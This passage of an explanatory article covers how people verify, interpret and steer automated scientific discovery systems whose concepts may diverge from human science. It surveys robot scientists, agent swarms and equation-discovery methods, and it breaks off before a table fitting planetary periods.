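# Overseeing automated discovery systems whose concepts differ from human science

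## What an automated discovery system is and what its overseers must do

In a 2022 study, roboticists at Columbia University gave a computer program video of a swinging double pendulum (two arms, one hanging from the other) and no information about physics. The program calculated that about 4.7 quantities describe the motion, compared with the textbook answer of four. It then computed four quantities of its own that were good enough to predict the following frames. Columbia Engineering (2022) reported that two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms, but the researchers could not match the other two to anything they tried.

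An automated discovery system, or discovery system for short, is a computer system that carries out one or more steps of research, such as proposing hypotheses, choosing experiments or finding laws. Some perform a single step. Others run a closed loop, proposing a hypothesis, testing it, and using the result to choose the next test without waiting for a person. The robot scientists that experiment on yeast work this way. A discovery system's overseers are the people who have to decide what to do with its output. They include the scientists who run it, the reviewers who judge its findings, and the engineers or regulators who may later rely on those findings.

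A variable is any quantity that can take different values, such as a planet's distance from the Sun. A model predicts the values of some variables from the values of others, and it may be a formula, a set of equations or a large computer program. A law is a short model that holds for a whole class of cases. Under Kepler's third law, for instance, the ratio $D^3/P^2$ is the same for every planet, where $D$ is the planet's distance from the Sun and $P$ is the time it takes to complete an orbit. State variables are quantities that together determine how a system will behave next. For a single pendulum, the arm's angle and angular velocity are enough.

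Many discovery systems rely on neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with adjustable numbers (weights) on the connections between them. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers. The resulting rule is spread across all the weights, and no person writes it down. The network also computes many intermediate numbers between input and output. Some of these act as latent variables, which are quantities that a model computes internally and that nobody measured or named in advance. The four numbers in the pendulum study are latent variables. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) call them "neural state variables" in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*.

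A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples, so a low error on those examples proves little. Researchers therefore hold some data out of training and use it only for testing. Success on this held-out data is the usual first evidence that a model has captured a regularity rather than just memorized the examples.

Surveys differ on how much a system must do by itself to count as an AI scientist or an autonomous research agent. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves "AI Scientist" for systems that join hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision. He excludes models that only predict, because people usually give such a model its problem, its training data, its measure of success and a fixed form for its inputs and outputs. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, require less. They count any system driven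 by a large language model (a neural network trained on text, like those behind chatbots) if the system, rather than a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. The pendulum program would meet neither definition, since it chose no experiments and used no language model. It did, however, supply its own representation of the problem, which King lists among the things people usually fix beforehand, and that is enough to give it concepts its makers do not share.

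### How a machine's concepts can move away from ours

Conceptual drift is the growing difference between a discovery system's concepts and those of human science. It can appear in how a finding combines quantities, in the quantities themselves, or in the questions the system takes up.

Unfamiliar combinations are the mildest form. Perovskites are a family of crystals with the formula ABX₃, useful in solar cells and catalysts, and chemists would like to know from the formula alone whether a compound will take the perovskite structure. Bartel, Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *New Tolerance Factor to Predict the Stability of Perovskite Oxides and Halides*, ran a computer search through a very large space of candidate formulas and came out with this one:

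$$\tau = \frac{r_X}{r_B} - n_A^2 + \frac{n_A\,\rho}{\ln \rho}, \qquad \text{where } \rho = \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

Here $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_X$ are the radii of the three ions and $n_A$ is the oxidation state of A, roughly its electric charge. Chemists had tabulated all of these for decades but had not combined them in this formula, with its logarithm. A value of $\tau$ below 4.18 predicts a perovskite, and the prediction is right for 92% of 576 compounds that experimenters had characterised, and for 94% of the 116 that the researchers had held out. In a similar case from astronomy, *Augmenting astrophysical scaling relations with machine learning* (2022) took the standard relation for estimating the mass of a galaxy cluster and added a term for how concentrated the cluster's gas is. This cut the scatter of the estimates by about a quarter in one range of masses. According to the paper, the extra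 term helps because it reduces the weight of the cluster's core, where the signal is noisier. So people can still make sense of an odd formula after a machine has produced it.

Unfamiliar quantities, such as the two unmatched numbers in the pendulum study, are harder. These are non-standard variables, meaning quantities in a machine's finding that have no accepted counterpart in the human science of the subject. People might still be able to form the concepts with effort. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, raise the stronger possibility that language models use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists at all. Part of their case is that the finite descriptions in a language can be listed one after another, but the ways of dividing an infinite space of internal states in two cannot, so there are more possible distinctions than descriptions.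 This argument is weaker than it seems, because most points on a ruler also have no finite description, yet people can still measure with one. Whether trained models actually use distinctions beyond human reach is an empirical question, as Pierucci and colleagues accept. The pendulum study does not settle it, because the failure to name two variables shows only that the known quantities the researchers tried did not fit.

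Other questions are unfamiliar, meaning that people could understand them but would be unlikely to ask them. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to look for such questions. The system broke 16,068 papers on language models into short statements of method and grouped these into 273 recurring ideas. One model scores how plausibly a set of ideas would occur together in a paper, and another scores how close the set is to the past work of existing groups of authors. The system then ranks all 3,353,896 combinations of three ideas, favouring those that are plausible but far from anyone's previous work. When it used only material from before 2025 and selected less than 1% of the candidates, its selections appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the rate expected by chance. For strictly new combinations, the best result was 3.24 times chance, as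 one would expect if ideas further from existing work are harder to predict.

*Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) had applied the same idea to materials, by searching for a material and a useful property that no one group of experts studies together. The resulting hypotheses are strange only because they are absent from the literature. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls such a system a "cultural alien", unfamiliar but understandable, and contrasts it with a "cognitive" alien. Scientists can test a cultural alien's unexpected hypothesis about a known material, but when a cognitive alien produces an unexplained variable, they first have to find out what it is.

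Conceptual drift is different from "concept drift", an established term in machine learning. In concept drift, a "concept" is the joint probability distribution $P(X, y)$ of the input features $X$ and the label $y$ that a model is meant to predict. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines drift as a change in that distribution between two times, $P_t(X,y) \neq P_{t+w}(X,y)$, where $w$ is the length of the window over which the change appears. For example, criminals may change their methods, so that the patterns a fraud detector learned last year no longer work. Conceptual drift can happen without any change in the data, since the pendulum obeys the same physics from the first frame to the last. Retraining on fresh data is a sensible remedy for concept drift, but it may not help with conceptual drift and may even make it worse, because the Columbia program computed a different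 set of variables each time the researchers restarted it.

### Verify, interpret, steer

Overseeing a discovery system consists of three tasks: verifying its findings (establishing that they are true), interpreting them (saying what they mean in human terms), and steering the system (influencing what it does next). In ordinary science, one person often does all three in an afternoon, so people can easily mistake them for a single activity.

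When a finding is opaque, overseers can test it without being able to interpret it. Suppose a sealed program prints a forecast of the next day's rainfall every evening. Anyone with a rain gauge can compare the forecasts with the actual rainfall for a year and measure how accurate they are, without learning how the program makes them. The pendulum study is in the same position, with video frames in place of the rain gauge. A year of comparisons can't give much confidence in forecasts for weather unlike any in that year, which is one practical reason to want an interpretation as well.

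The opposite failure, an account that everyone understands and that is wrong, is at least as common. For over ninety years chemists have judged candidate perovskites by a rule from Victor Goldschmidt, who treated the ions as hard balls and asked whether they would pack:

$$t = \frac{r_A + r_X}{\sqrt{2}\,(r_B + r_X)}$$

When $t$ equals 1 the balls fit together exactly, and the further $t$ lies from 1 the worse the fit. The rule is easy to understand, but when Bartel and colleagues applied it to their 576 compounds, using the cut-offs that suited it best, it was right for only 74% of them and labelled 51% of the non-perovskites as perovskites. For iodides it was right only a third of the time. Lanthanum aluminate (LaAlO₃) and sodium beryllium chloride (NaBeCl₃) both have a $t$ of about 1.0, so the rule classifies both as perovskites, but only the first is one, because the beryllium ion is too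 small to hold six chlorines around it. Bartel and colleagues explain that chemists had mistakenly used the packing argument, which shows when the structure could form, to predict when it does form.

The machine's formula classifies both compounds correctly, but only part of it can be interpreted. Its first term, $r_X/r_B$, measures whether the B ion is large enough for its site, and beryllium is too small. The logarithm does not correspond to any step in Goldschmidt's argument. A finding can therefore be well verified but only partly interpreted for years.

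Scientists disagree about whether reproducibility or interpretability matters more. Malone, in *AI's black box problem*, quotes the theoretical physicist David Sutherland, who puts reproducibility first. Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue nearly the opposite in *Automated Scientific Discovery*, writing that a model that nobody can communicate to a community of researchers "hardly qualifies as scientific". They disagree partly because Sutherland is asking what makes an output trustworthy, while Kramer and colleagues are asking what makes it a contribution to a science that other people can build on.

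Steering can also proceed without the other two, up to a point. An experimenter can find a latent variable inside a network, change its value and record the effect on the output without knowing what the variable stands for. Pierucci and colleagues base their whole programme on this separation between identifying a representation and interpreting it. More crudely, a person can set the topic of a run and switch it off. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that people can stay in control of research they cannot follow if they set the goals, can stop the runs, and have machine checks and audited reviews. But they also want enough people who know a field well enough to audit a sample of results and judge where the work should go next, and they write elsewhere in the paper that people cannot steer results nobody understands. The two positions are compatible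 if steering can be coarse or fine. A person can stop a run without understanding its results, but needs to understand a good deal to decide which of a thousand results deserves the next month of laboratory time.

### How far automation had gone by 2026

These concerns had little practical importance while discovery systems were few and slow. King now concludes that machines can perform the individual components of science and that the remaining problem is integrating them. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, observes that in some research settings the human role has already shrunk to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

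Gusev and Bernal Neira tried this in their own fields. They gave swarms of ordinary coding agents (language models connected to tools and run in a loop) a short statement of scope, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months, and they have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026) also identifies verification as the bottleneck. It adds that many of a field's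 rules, such as its significance thresholds and sampling assumptions, are not written down anywhere, so an automatic checker that lacks them cannot detect when they are broken.

The most extreme case is from mathematics. In September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into a form a computer could check, and checking it, took another 17 hours. Mathematicians were still working through the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira finished their paper later that month.

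Overseers have fewer records to work from than this pace requires. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems that a reader could in principle run, and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% report any method of checking whether a result is new. Nine of the systems feed their results into the next experiment. Only one of those nine validates its results with an external check inside that loop, and it predates agents built on language models. The percentages are a rough guide because the sample is small and leans heavily towards research on AI itself, and because the people classifying the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about released files.

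These figures measure a backlog, which can consist entirely of familiar ideas, so they don't measure conceptual drift. Language models learn from human writing, and Artiles and colleagues found that when asked for novel research ideas, these models tend to return to fashionable ones, which is the reverse of drift. Models that learn directly from measurements, as the pendulum program did, are the most likely to contain non-standard variables. Still, the backlog makes drift harder to deal with, because a reviewer who is months behind on ordinary results will not spend weeks trying to understand a variable with no name. Kramer and colleagues think that finding latent variables people can interpret may be the biggest open problem in this part of the field. They found very few systems that both run autonomously and report their results in a form that working scientists use. Their main example,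 Jan Żytkow's coupling of an equation-finding program to electrochemistry experiments, dates from 1990.

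## How a closed loop of hypothesis and experiment runs

The first machine to make new scientific findings through a closed loop was Adam, a robot that Ross King and his colleagues built in the 2000s to study the genetics of baker's yeast. A yeast cell lives by a large network of chemical reactions, most of which depend on an enzyme, a protein that speeds up one particular reaction. Genes carry the instructions for making enzymes. For some reactions in yeast, biologists knew that an enzyme must exist but not which gene encodes it, and Adam searched for the missing genes. Its loop had six steps:

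1. Form hypotheses. Adam took genes known to encode the enzyme in other species and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. Each match became a hypothesis of the form "gene G encodes enzyme E".
2. Predict their consequences. If G encodes E, yeast without G should respond differently from ordinary yeast when its food contains substances that E works on.
3. Choose an experiment. Adam looked for combinations of strain and food on which the rival hypotheses disagreed.
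4. Run it. The robot grew the strains and measured how dense each culture became over time.
5. Update beliefs. Hypotheses that had predicted the growth correctly became more probable, and the others less so.
6. Store the result, so that the next round starts from it.

King stresses that Adam held its background biology and its competing hypotheses in formal logic, so both were explicit statements that a person could read. His team reported in *Science* in 2009 that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 such enzymes, and that the growth data supported 12 hypotheses that had no earlier evidence. The team then confirmed some of these conclusions by hand.

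### Choosing the most informative experiment

Step 3 has a standard mathematical treatment. Suppose a system gives each hypothesis $h$ a probability $P(h)$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, measured in bits:

$$H[P(h)] = -\sum_h P(h)\,\log_2 P(h)$$

Two equally likely hypotheses give exactly one bit, and certainty gives zero. The expected information gain of an experiment $e$ is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, where the average runs over the possible outcomes $o$:

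$$\text{EIG}(e) = H[P(h)] - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\; H[P(h \mid o, e)]$$

The probabilities after the experiment come from Bayes' rule, $P(h \mid o,e) = P(o \mid h,e)\,P(h)\,/\,P(o \mid e)$.

In an invented example, either gene G1 or gene G2 encodes a missing enzyme, each with probability 0.5. Two tests are available, and in each the yeast may grow slowly or normally.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
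| Chance of slow growth if G1 is the gene | 90% | 80% |
| Chance of slow growth if G2 is the gene | 10% | 60% |
| Probability of G1 after slow growth | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Probability of G1 after normal growth | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.469 bits | 0.965 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.531 bits | 0.035 bits |

Test A is about fifteen times as informative. Both hypotheses predict slow growth in Test B, so seeing it would barely change how likely each one is. A system that also considers cost might still choose Test B if it were fifty times cheaper.

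The formula assigns probabilities only to hypotheses already on the list. If a third gene, G3, is the right one, Test A will probably show normal growth, and the system will then put the probability of G2 at 0.90. The loop's calculations won't reveal the mistake until later results fit neither gene. An overseer therefore needs to see the list as well as the final probabilities.

King's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs by screening chemical compounds and using the results to choose which to screen next. Its loop served mainly to find better compounds and only secondarily to decide between explanations. King sees Adam as the ancestor of AI Scientists and Eve as the ancestor of the self-driving laboratory, which selects, runs and analyses physical experiments within a fixed domain. He puts "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out research on a computer and need not interact with the physical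 world, in a separate class, and assistants that work under close human direction in another.

### AutoSciLab: generated experiments and compressed results

Adam chose among experiments that its designers had described in advance, whereas *AutoSciLab* (Desai, Addamane and colleagues, 2025) generates its own. Its main problem was to steer the light from a metasurface, a chip covered in structures smaller than a wavelength of light. The chip glows when a laser shines on it, and the pattern of the laser light affects the direction of the glow. The researchers wanted patterns with high directivity, which send much of the glow in one chosen direction.

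AutoSciLab first trains an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one squeezes each pattern down to a few numbers and the other rebuilds the pattern from them. New numbers fed into the second network produce patterns that nobody has drawn. To decide which to try, the system fits a statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the results so far. For every untried point $z'$ this model estimates the likely directivity $f(z')$ and how uncertain the estimate is. The system then picks the point with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far, $f_{\text{best}}$:

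$$\text{EI}(z') = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; f(z') - f_{\text{best}})\big]$$

This differs from information gain. It favours experiments that might beat the record, whether or not they would settle a disagreement between hypotheses.

A second autoencoder then compresses the experiments that the search visited into new latent variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$. During its training, a penalty pushes $z_1$ to line up with a quantity that physicists already consider relevant, the local slope of the pattern (how quickly the brightness changes across the chip). Finally, a network whose units compute familiar functions, such as sines and squares, looks for a link between the latent variables and directivity. The system prunes its weakest connections until a short formula remains:

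$$D_e = 0.0467z_1^2 - 0.0265z_2^2 - 0.175z_1 - 0.0955z_1z_2 + 0.22z_2 + 2.707$$

The search found patterns with three to four times the directivity of those in the training set, using about a tenth as many experiments as a standard search method. That comparison used a neural network that imitates the experiment. The researchers also report that the search could find promising patterns on the real, noisy apparatus, but they treat this as a proof of concept.

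The system also recovered two known laws with a good deal of help. For the height of a thrown object, the researchers set the search to look for paths with constant acceleration $g$ and supplied the autoencoder with the information that upward launch speed matters. For the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism, they skipped the generator and the autoencoder and used the known solution to transform the data, leaving $\sinh(2\beta)$ as the target, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. The equation learner returned $1.01\sinh(1.96\beta) + 0.1\beta - 0.1$. These tests show that the parts work, but they are weak evidence that the system would have found either law unaided.

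Desai and colleagues place AutoSciLab at "level 4" on a six-level autonomy scale that Kramer and colleagues proposed, and list what people still decide: the training patterns, the prior knowledge built into the second autoencoder, and the set of available functions. They estimate a two-million-fold gain over human researchers on the light problem by multiplying three ratios: 1,000 for needing fewer experiments, 1,000 for the greater variety of patterns, and only 2 for better results. A generator can easily produce varied patterns, so the total is a poor measure of how much the system discovered.

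### SciExplorer: a language model with general tools

In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) gave the whole loop to a language model, GPT-5 Pro. Their system, SciExplorer, is given a simulated physical system but not its equations. It can set starting conditions and observe what happens, write and run Python code, draw plots, and simulate its own candidate equations. A short, general prompt instructs it to list many hypotheses, run at least five varied experiments, and check at each step which hypotheses still fit. The model chooses each experiment by reasoning in words rather than by using a formula, and at the end it submits its equations as code.

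Nägele and Marquardt scored results on the mechanical systems with $R^2$, which is 1 when the submitted equations match the true ones and 0 when they do no better than always guessing the average. The discovery system made five attempts at each mechanical system and found the correct model at least once for all but two. For waves and fields, it made six attempts at each case and succeeded at least once in all but one. Runs on the mechanical systems took from a few minutes to over an hour and a half. In all six attempts at one model of interacting quantum particles with adjustable settings, the discovery system found the right structure but was wrong by a factor of two.

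A person can pick the best of five runs without knowing the correct model by comparing the candidates on new experiments. The system could also pick the best run itself when one of them had found the correct model. When none had, it often chose a model that looked qualitatively right over the one with the best numerical fit.

It did worst on systems unlike those in textbooks, such as a particle moving in an arbitrary force field the researchers had made up. It also tended to settle early on one family of models and keep it even when the fit was poor. Nägele and Marquardt infer that its success elsewhere depends on physics the language model learned in training.

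### Where conceptual drift can enter

The language in which a system states its hypotheses limits what it can propose. Adam's language had terms for genes, enzymes and reactions, so a biologist could read every hypothesis, but the robot could never have proposed a new kind of entity. King considers it an unsolved problem how a machine might change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify. AutoSciLab takes its functions, but not its variables, from a list written by humans. SciExplorer writes Python, which can express nearly anything, but so far its training has kept it close to familiar physics. An overseer can inspect Adam's vocabulary, AutoSciLab's list of functions or SciExplorer's submitted code, but nobody can list the hypotheses that a language model would never think of. The best available check is to test the model on systems with known but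 unusual laws, as Nägele and Marquardt did.

In some of SciExplorer's hardest tasks, the system observes only some of the particles and has to infer the rest. Because its answer may contain a different number of hidden particles from the true system, Nägele and Marquardt score it only on the motion of the visible ones. A model that gets the hidden particles wrong can therefore still get full marks, much as the pendulum program predicted video frames from quantities that nobody could name.

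AutoSciLab's new variables appear in the compression step. Its final equation is short and easy to plot, but it is only as intelligible as $z_1$ and $z_2$. The penalty that ties $z_1$ to slope compares experiments in pairs and checks only which of the two has the higher value. So $z_1$ should rise with the slope, but not necessarily in proportion to it, and the coefficient 0.0467 can't be read as an amount of directivity per unit of slope. The paper's main text gives no clear counterpart for $z_2$, although the researchers had supplied curvature as a second relevant quantity. An overseer can check how closely each latent variable follows known quantities, and can also change one latent variable, rebuild the pattern and see what changes. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty assumes the prior knowledge is correct, which may not hold in cutting-edge research.

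Stored results can carry drift from one round to the next. AutoSciLab's search treats two experiments as similar if the first autoencoder places them close together, whether or not a physicist would. The second autoencoder then learns only from the experiments the search selected. A quirk in how the first autoencoder places experiments can therefore affect which data are collected, and so affects any later human analysis of those data. The remedy is to keep the full list of experiments and run a random sample of those the system did not select.

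In SciExplorer, the model names each stored result itself. It receives only the dimensions of arrays with ten or more entries, so any other information about them must come from the plots and calculations it chooses to run. Nägele and Marquardt publish the logs of every run, which lets a reader follow these choices. The logs give an incomplete account of the reasoning because the model often left out written answers that its prompt required. Adam's records were more systematic. The 2009 report describes a structure of more than 10,000 research units that linked 6.6 million growth measurements to their logical descriptions.

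### Large groups of agents in late 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with finding the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Claude was asked to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the search used 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and ran each task while a second reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and sent 19 reports to people.

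One of those reports described an enzyme in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. An agent had noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue that this matters because ordinary search software sorts sequences by features someone chose beforehand and so misses other kinds of anomaly. They also trace the agent's remark to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, so in this case the model's internal concept has a plain human name.

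Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and found that the cell produces a set of distinct short RNAs from the repeats. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or learned what the system does. The agents could search and check in a closed loop within a database, but the laboratory part of the loop still depended on people. In October OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a similar division of labour, with agents picking out leads from data on millions of brain cells. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, call the full biomedical loop "still often anecdotal", since each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

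Several biologists objected to the word "discovery". O'Donnell (2026), in *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, quotes a widely shared post by one of them, who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out what the cluster does is harder. O'Donnell also reports a broader complaint that AI companies present AI as a discoverer, while scientists would treat it as an instrument, like a microscope. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned of it from his conversations with Claude, which Anthropic denies.

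For oversight, credit is partly about who answers for the result. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that such systems do not qualify as authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. Pennock also rejects the term "scientist" for them. On this view, the people who use the agents must supervise them, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work. That argument holds even if the agents did notice something no one had seen. If Mestre's claim is correct, the finding is less new, and human biologists had reached the same concept by themselves.

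A larger test of novelty followed in November. In a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, 35 human-run laboratories operated 936 agents for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and the agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). Two Gemini models then compared 202 of these studies with matched human preprints on a 10-point scale, without seeing the authors' names. The agents' papers scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour but 0.39 lower on novelty.

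The gap was much wider in continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without losing old ones. Of 166 human papers on the subject, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. This comparison favors the human papers, because leading conferences had selected them and the agent studies had gone through no such selection. In separate trials, agents that could see each other's scores clustered around an early leader. Sharing results can therefore narrow a group's ideas as well as pass strange ones on.

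The agents were also better at checking numbers than at interpreting them. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. An overseer who read that claim without checking the logs might have mistaken a technical fault for an unfamiliar phenomenon.

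Other evidence on novelty is mixed, and much of it relies on AI judges. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), AI reviewers gave low marks for novelty and generality to five papers whose questions an agent had chosen. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met an AI reviewer's standard for acceptance, but that measures overall quality more than new concepts. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, gives a reason for caution about all such scores. When 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas derived from their own papers, automated judges agreed with them only weakly. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, so a good but unfamiliar idea might score badly with either kind of judge. The same study found that models without step-by-step reasoning converge on similar ideas, while reasoning models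 produce more varied ones.

These results suggest that current language-model systems show little conceptual drift in what they write. Four in five of the agents' continual-learning studies introduced nothing new of any kind, so they could not have introduced an alien concept. But the evidence covers written research, most of it about machine learning, where the agents worked with human code and human measures. An agent can also train a neural network on raw measurements as one of its tools. That network's compression step could then introduce non-standard variables, even if the agent's report used only familiar terms.

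## How programs find equations in data

In equation discovery, also known as symbolic regression, a program searches for a formula that fits data, finding both the form of the formula and its constants. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form, such as a straight line, and the computer finds only the slope and intercept. A short equation is easy to read if its variables are familiar, and people supply the variables in most equation discovery.

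### BACON and Kepler's third law

The best-known early program is BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed in several versions from the late 1970s. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe the three rules it uses to relate two quantities:

- If one quantity rises as the other rises, define their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, define their product.
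- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose as a law that it always has that value.

BACON treats the quantities it defines the same way as measured ones, so it can apply the rules to quantities they have already produced. The table shows how it reaches Kepler's third law, with the distance $D$ in multiples of Earth's and the period $P$ in Earth years.

| Planet | $D$ | $P$ | $D/P$ | $D^2/P$ | $D^3/P^2$ |
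|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

$D$ and $P$ rise together, so BACON defines $D/P$. That ratio falls as $D$ rises, so the program multiplies it by $D$ to get $D^2/P$. $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, so the program multiplies these two terms to get $D^3/P^2$, which is the same for all three planets to within about 0.1%. The distances are close to those Kepler had. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* lists 1.524 for Mars and 5.202 for Jupiter, from the astronomer Tycho Brahe.

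Jupiter's small excess is a real effect, because in Newton's later version of the law $D^3/P^2$ is proportional to the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass. BACON treats a quantity as constant if it varies by less than a set tolerance, so the choice of tolerance determines which effects the program will miss.

With more than two variables, BACON holds all but one fixed and finds a simple law, then varies the next one and studies how the constants in that law change. It recovered forms of the ideal gas law and Coulomb's law this way. It could also invent a quantity. When it studied the final temperature of two liquids after mixing, the constants changed whenever mercury or alcohol replaced water. BACON therefore assigned each substance a number, which physicists call specific heat: 1.0 for water, 0.0332 for mercury and 0.456 for ethyl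 alcohol. At first the numbers only restated the measurements, so the law that used them was true by definition. It became a claim about the world when the same numbers worked for new pairs of liquids. An overseer can test any variable a machine invents in the same way, by checking whether its assigned values work in new cases.

Langley and Żytkow concede that BACON was poor at finding where a law stops holding. The mixing law, for example, fails when a liquid freezes or boils. Żytkow's later program FAHRENHEIT looked for these limits by changing a variable in larger and larger steps until the law failed, then narrowing down where the failure began.

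### Modern search methods

BACON follows one path through the possible formulas. Eureqa, whose algorithm Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published in 2009, explores many at once by a process modelled on evolution. It stores each formula as an expression tree, in which the branching points are operations and the ends are variables or constants. The formula $D\sqrt{D}$, for instance, is a multiplication with two branches, one ending in $D$ and the other passing through a square root to a second $D$. The search then runs as follows:

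1. Generate a population of random formulas.
2. Adjust their constants and measure how badly each one fits the data.
3. Discard many of the worse ones.
4. Make new formulas by changing a piece of a survivor (mutation) or by swapping branches between two survivors (crossover).
5. Return to step 2 with the new population.

Schmidt and Lipson wanted conservation laws, which state that some combination of variables never changes. This creates a difficulty, because $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$ never changes either, whatever the pendulum does. They therefore required a formula to predict how the variables change relative to one another. If $f(x,y)$ is constant, then

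$$\frac{dx}{dy} = -\frac{\partial f/\partial y}{\partial f/\partial x}$$

and the program can compare the right-hand side with the measured changes. For $\sin^2\theta + \cos^2\theta$ both derivatives are zero, so it predicts nothing and fails. Eureqa recovered the energy law of a real double pendulum, working from angles and angular velocities that motion tracking supplied. It later produced an accurate equation for a biological system that its users could not explain.

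PySR, a free program that Miles Cranmer described in 2023, uses the same basic method. It evolves several populations of formulas in parallel and moves formulas between them. Between rounds of evolution, it simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants precisely. Scientists also use PySR to fit formulas to trained neural networks.

SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, avoids evolution altogether. It looks for equations that describe how a system changes over time. A person first lists candidate terms, such as $1, x, y, x^2, xy$ and $\sin x$, and the program calculates the value of each term at every moment in the data. With those values as the columns of a matrix $\Theta(X)$, the problem becomes

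$$\dot{X} = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

where $\dot{X}$ holds the measured rates of change and $\Xi$ the unknown coefficients. SINDy assumes that most of the coefficients are zero. It solves for all of them by least squares, sets any below a threshold to zero, solves again with the terms that are left, and repeats until the list stops changing. The Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, show how much this removes. Three variables have 56 possible terms up to the fifth power, which makes 168 coefficients for three equations, and only seven of them differ from zero. The method is fast, but it can only find sums of terms on the list, and noise in the data makes the rates of change hard to estimate.

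AI Feynman, which Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark published in 2020, breaks a problem into smaller ones before searching. For example, Newton's law of gravity for two bodies has nine inputs: the gravitational constant, two masses and six position coordinates. Because both sides of an equation must have the same units, the program can replace the nine inputs with six ratios. It then trains a neural network to fit the data and uses the network to test for symmetries. If moving both bodies by the same amount makes no difference, only the distance between them matters, and two such symmetries reduce the six inputs to four. The program can also find that the mass ratio multiplies the rest of the expression, and then solve for the two parts separately. AI Feynman recovered all 100 equations in a test set drawn mainly from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, compared with 71 for Eureqa.

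### Trading accuracy against complexity

A long enough formula can fit any data, including the noise. Equation-finding programs therefore charge for length, and a common objective is

$$\min_f \;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\, C(f)$$

The first term is the average squared error over $n$ data points. $C(f)$ measures complexity, often as the number of nodes in the expression tree, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each node. Nobody knows the right value of $\lambda$ in advance, so Eureqa and PySR return a set of formulas, called the Pareto front, and let a person choose. A formula is on the front if no other formula is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and better on one of the two.

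The next table shows five formulas for $P$ fitted to Earth, Mars and Jupiter. Saturn, which is held out, has a distance of 9.539 and a year of 29.46 Earth years.

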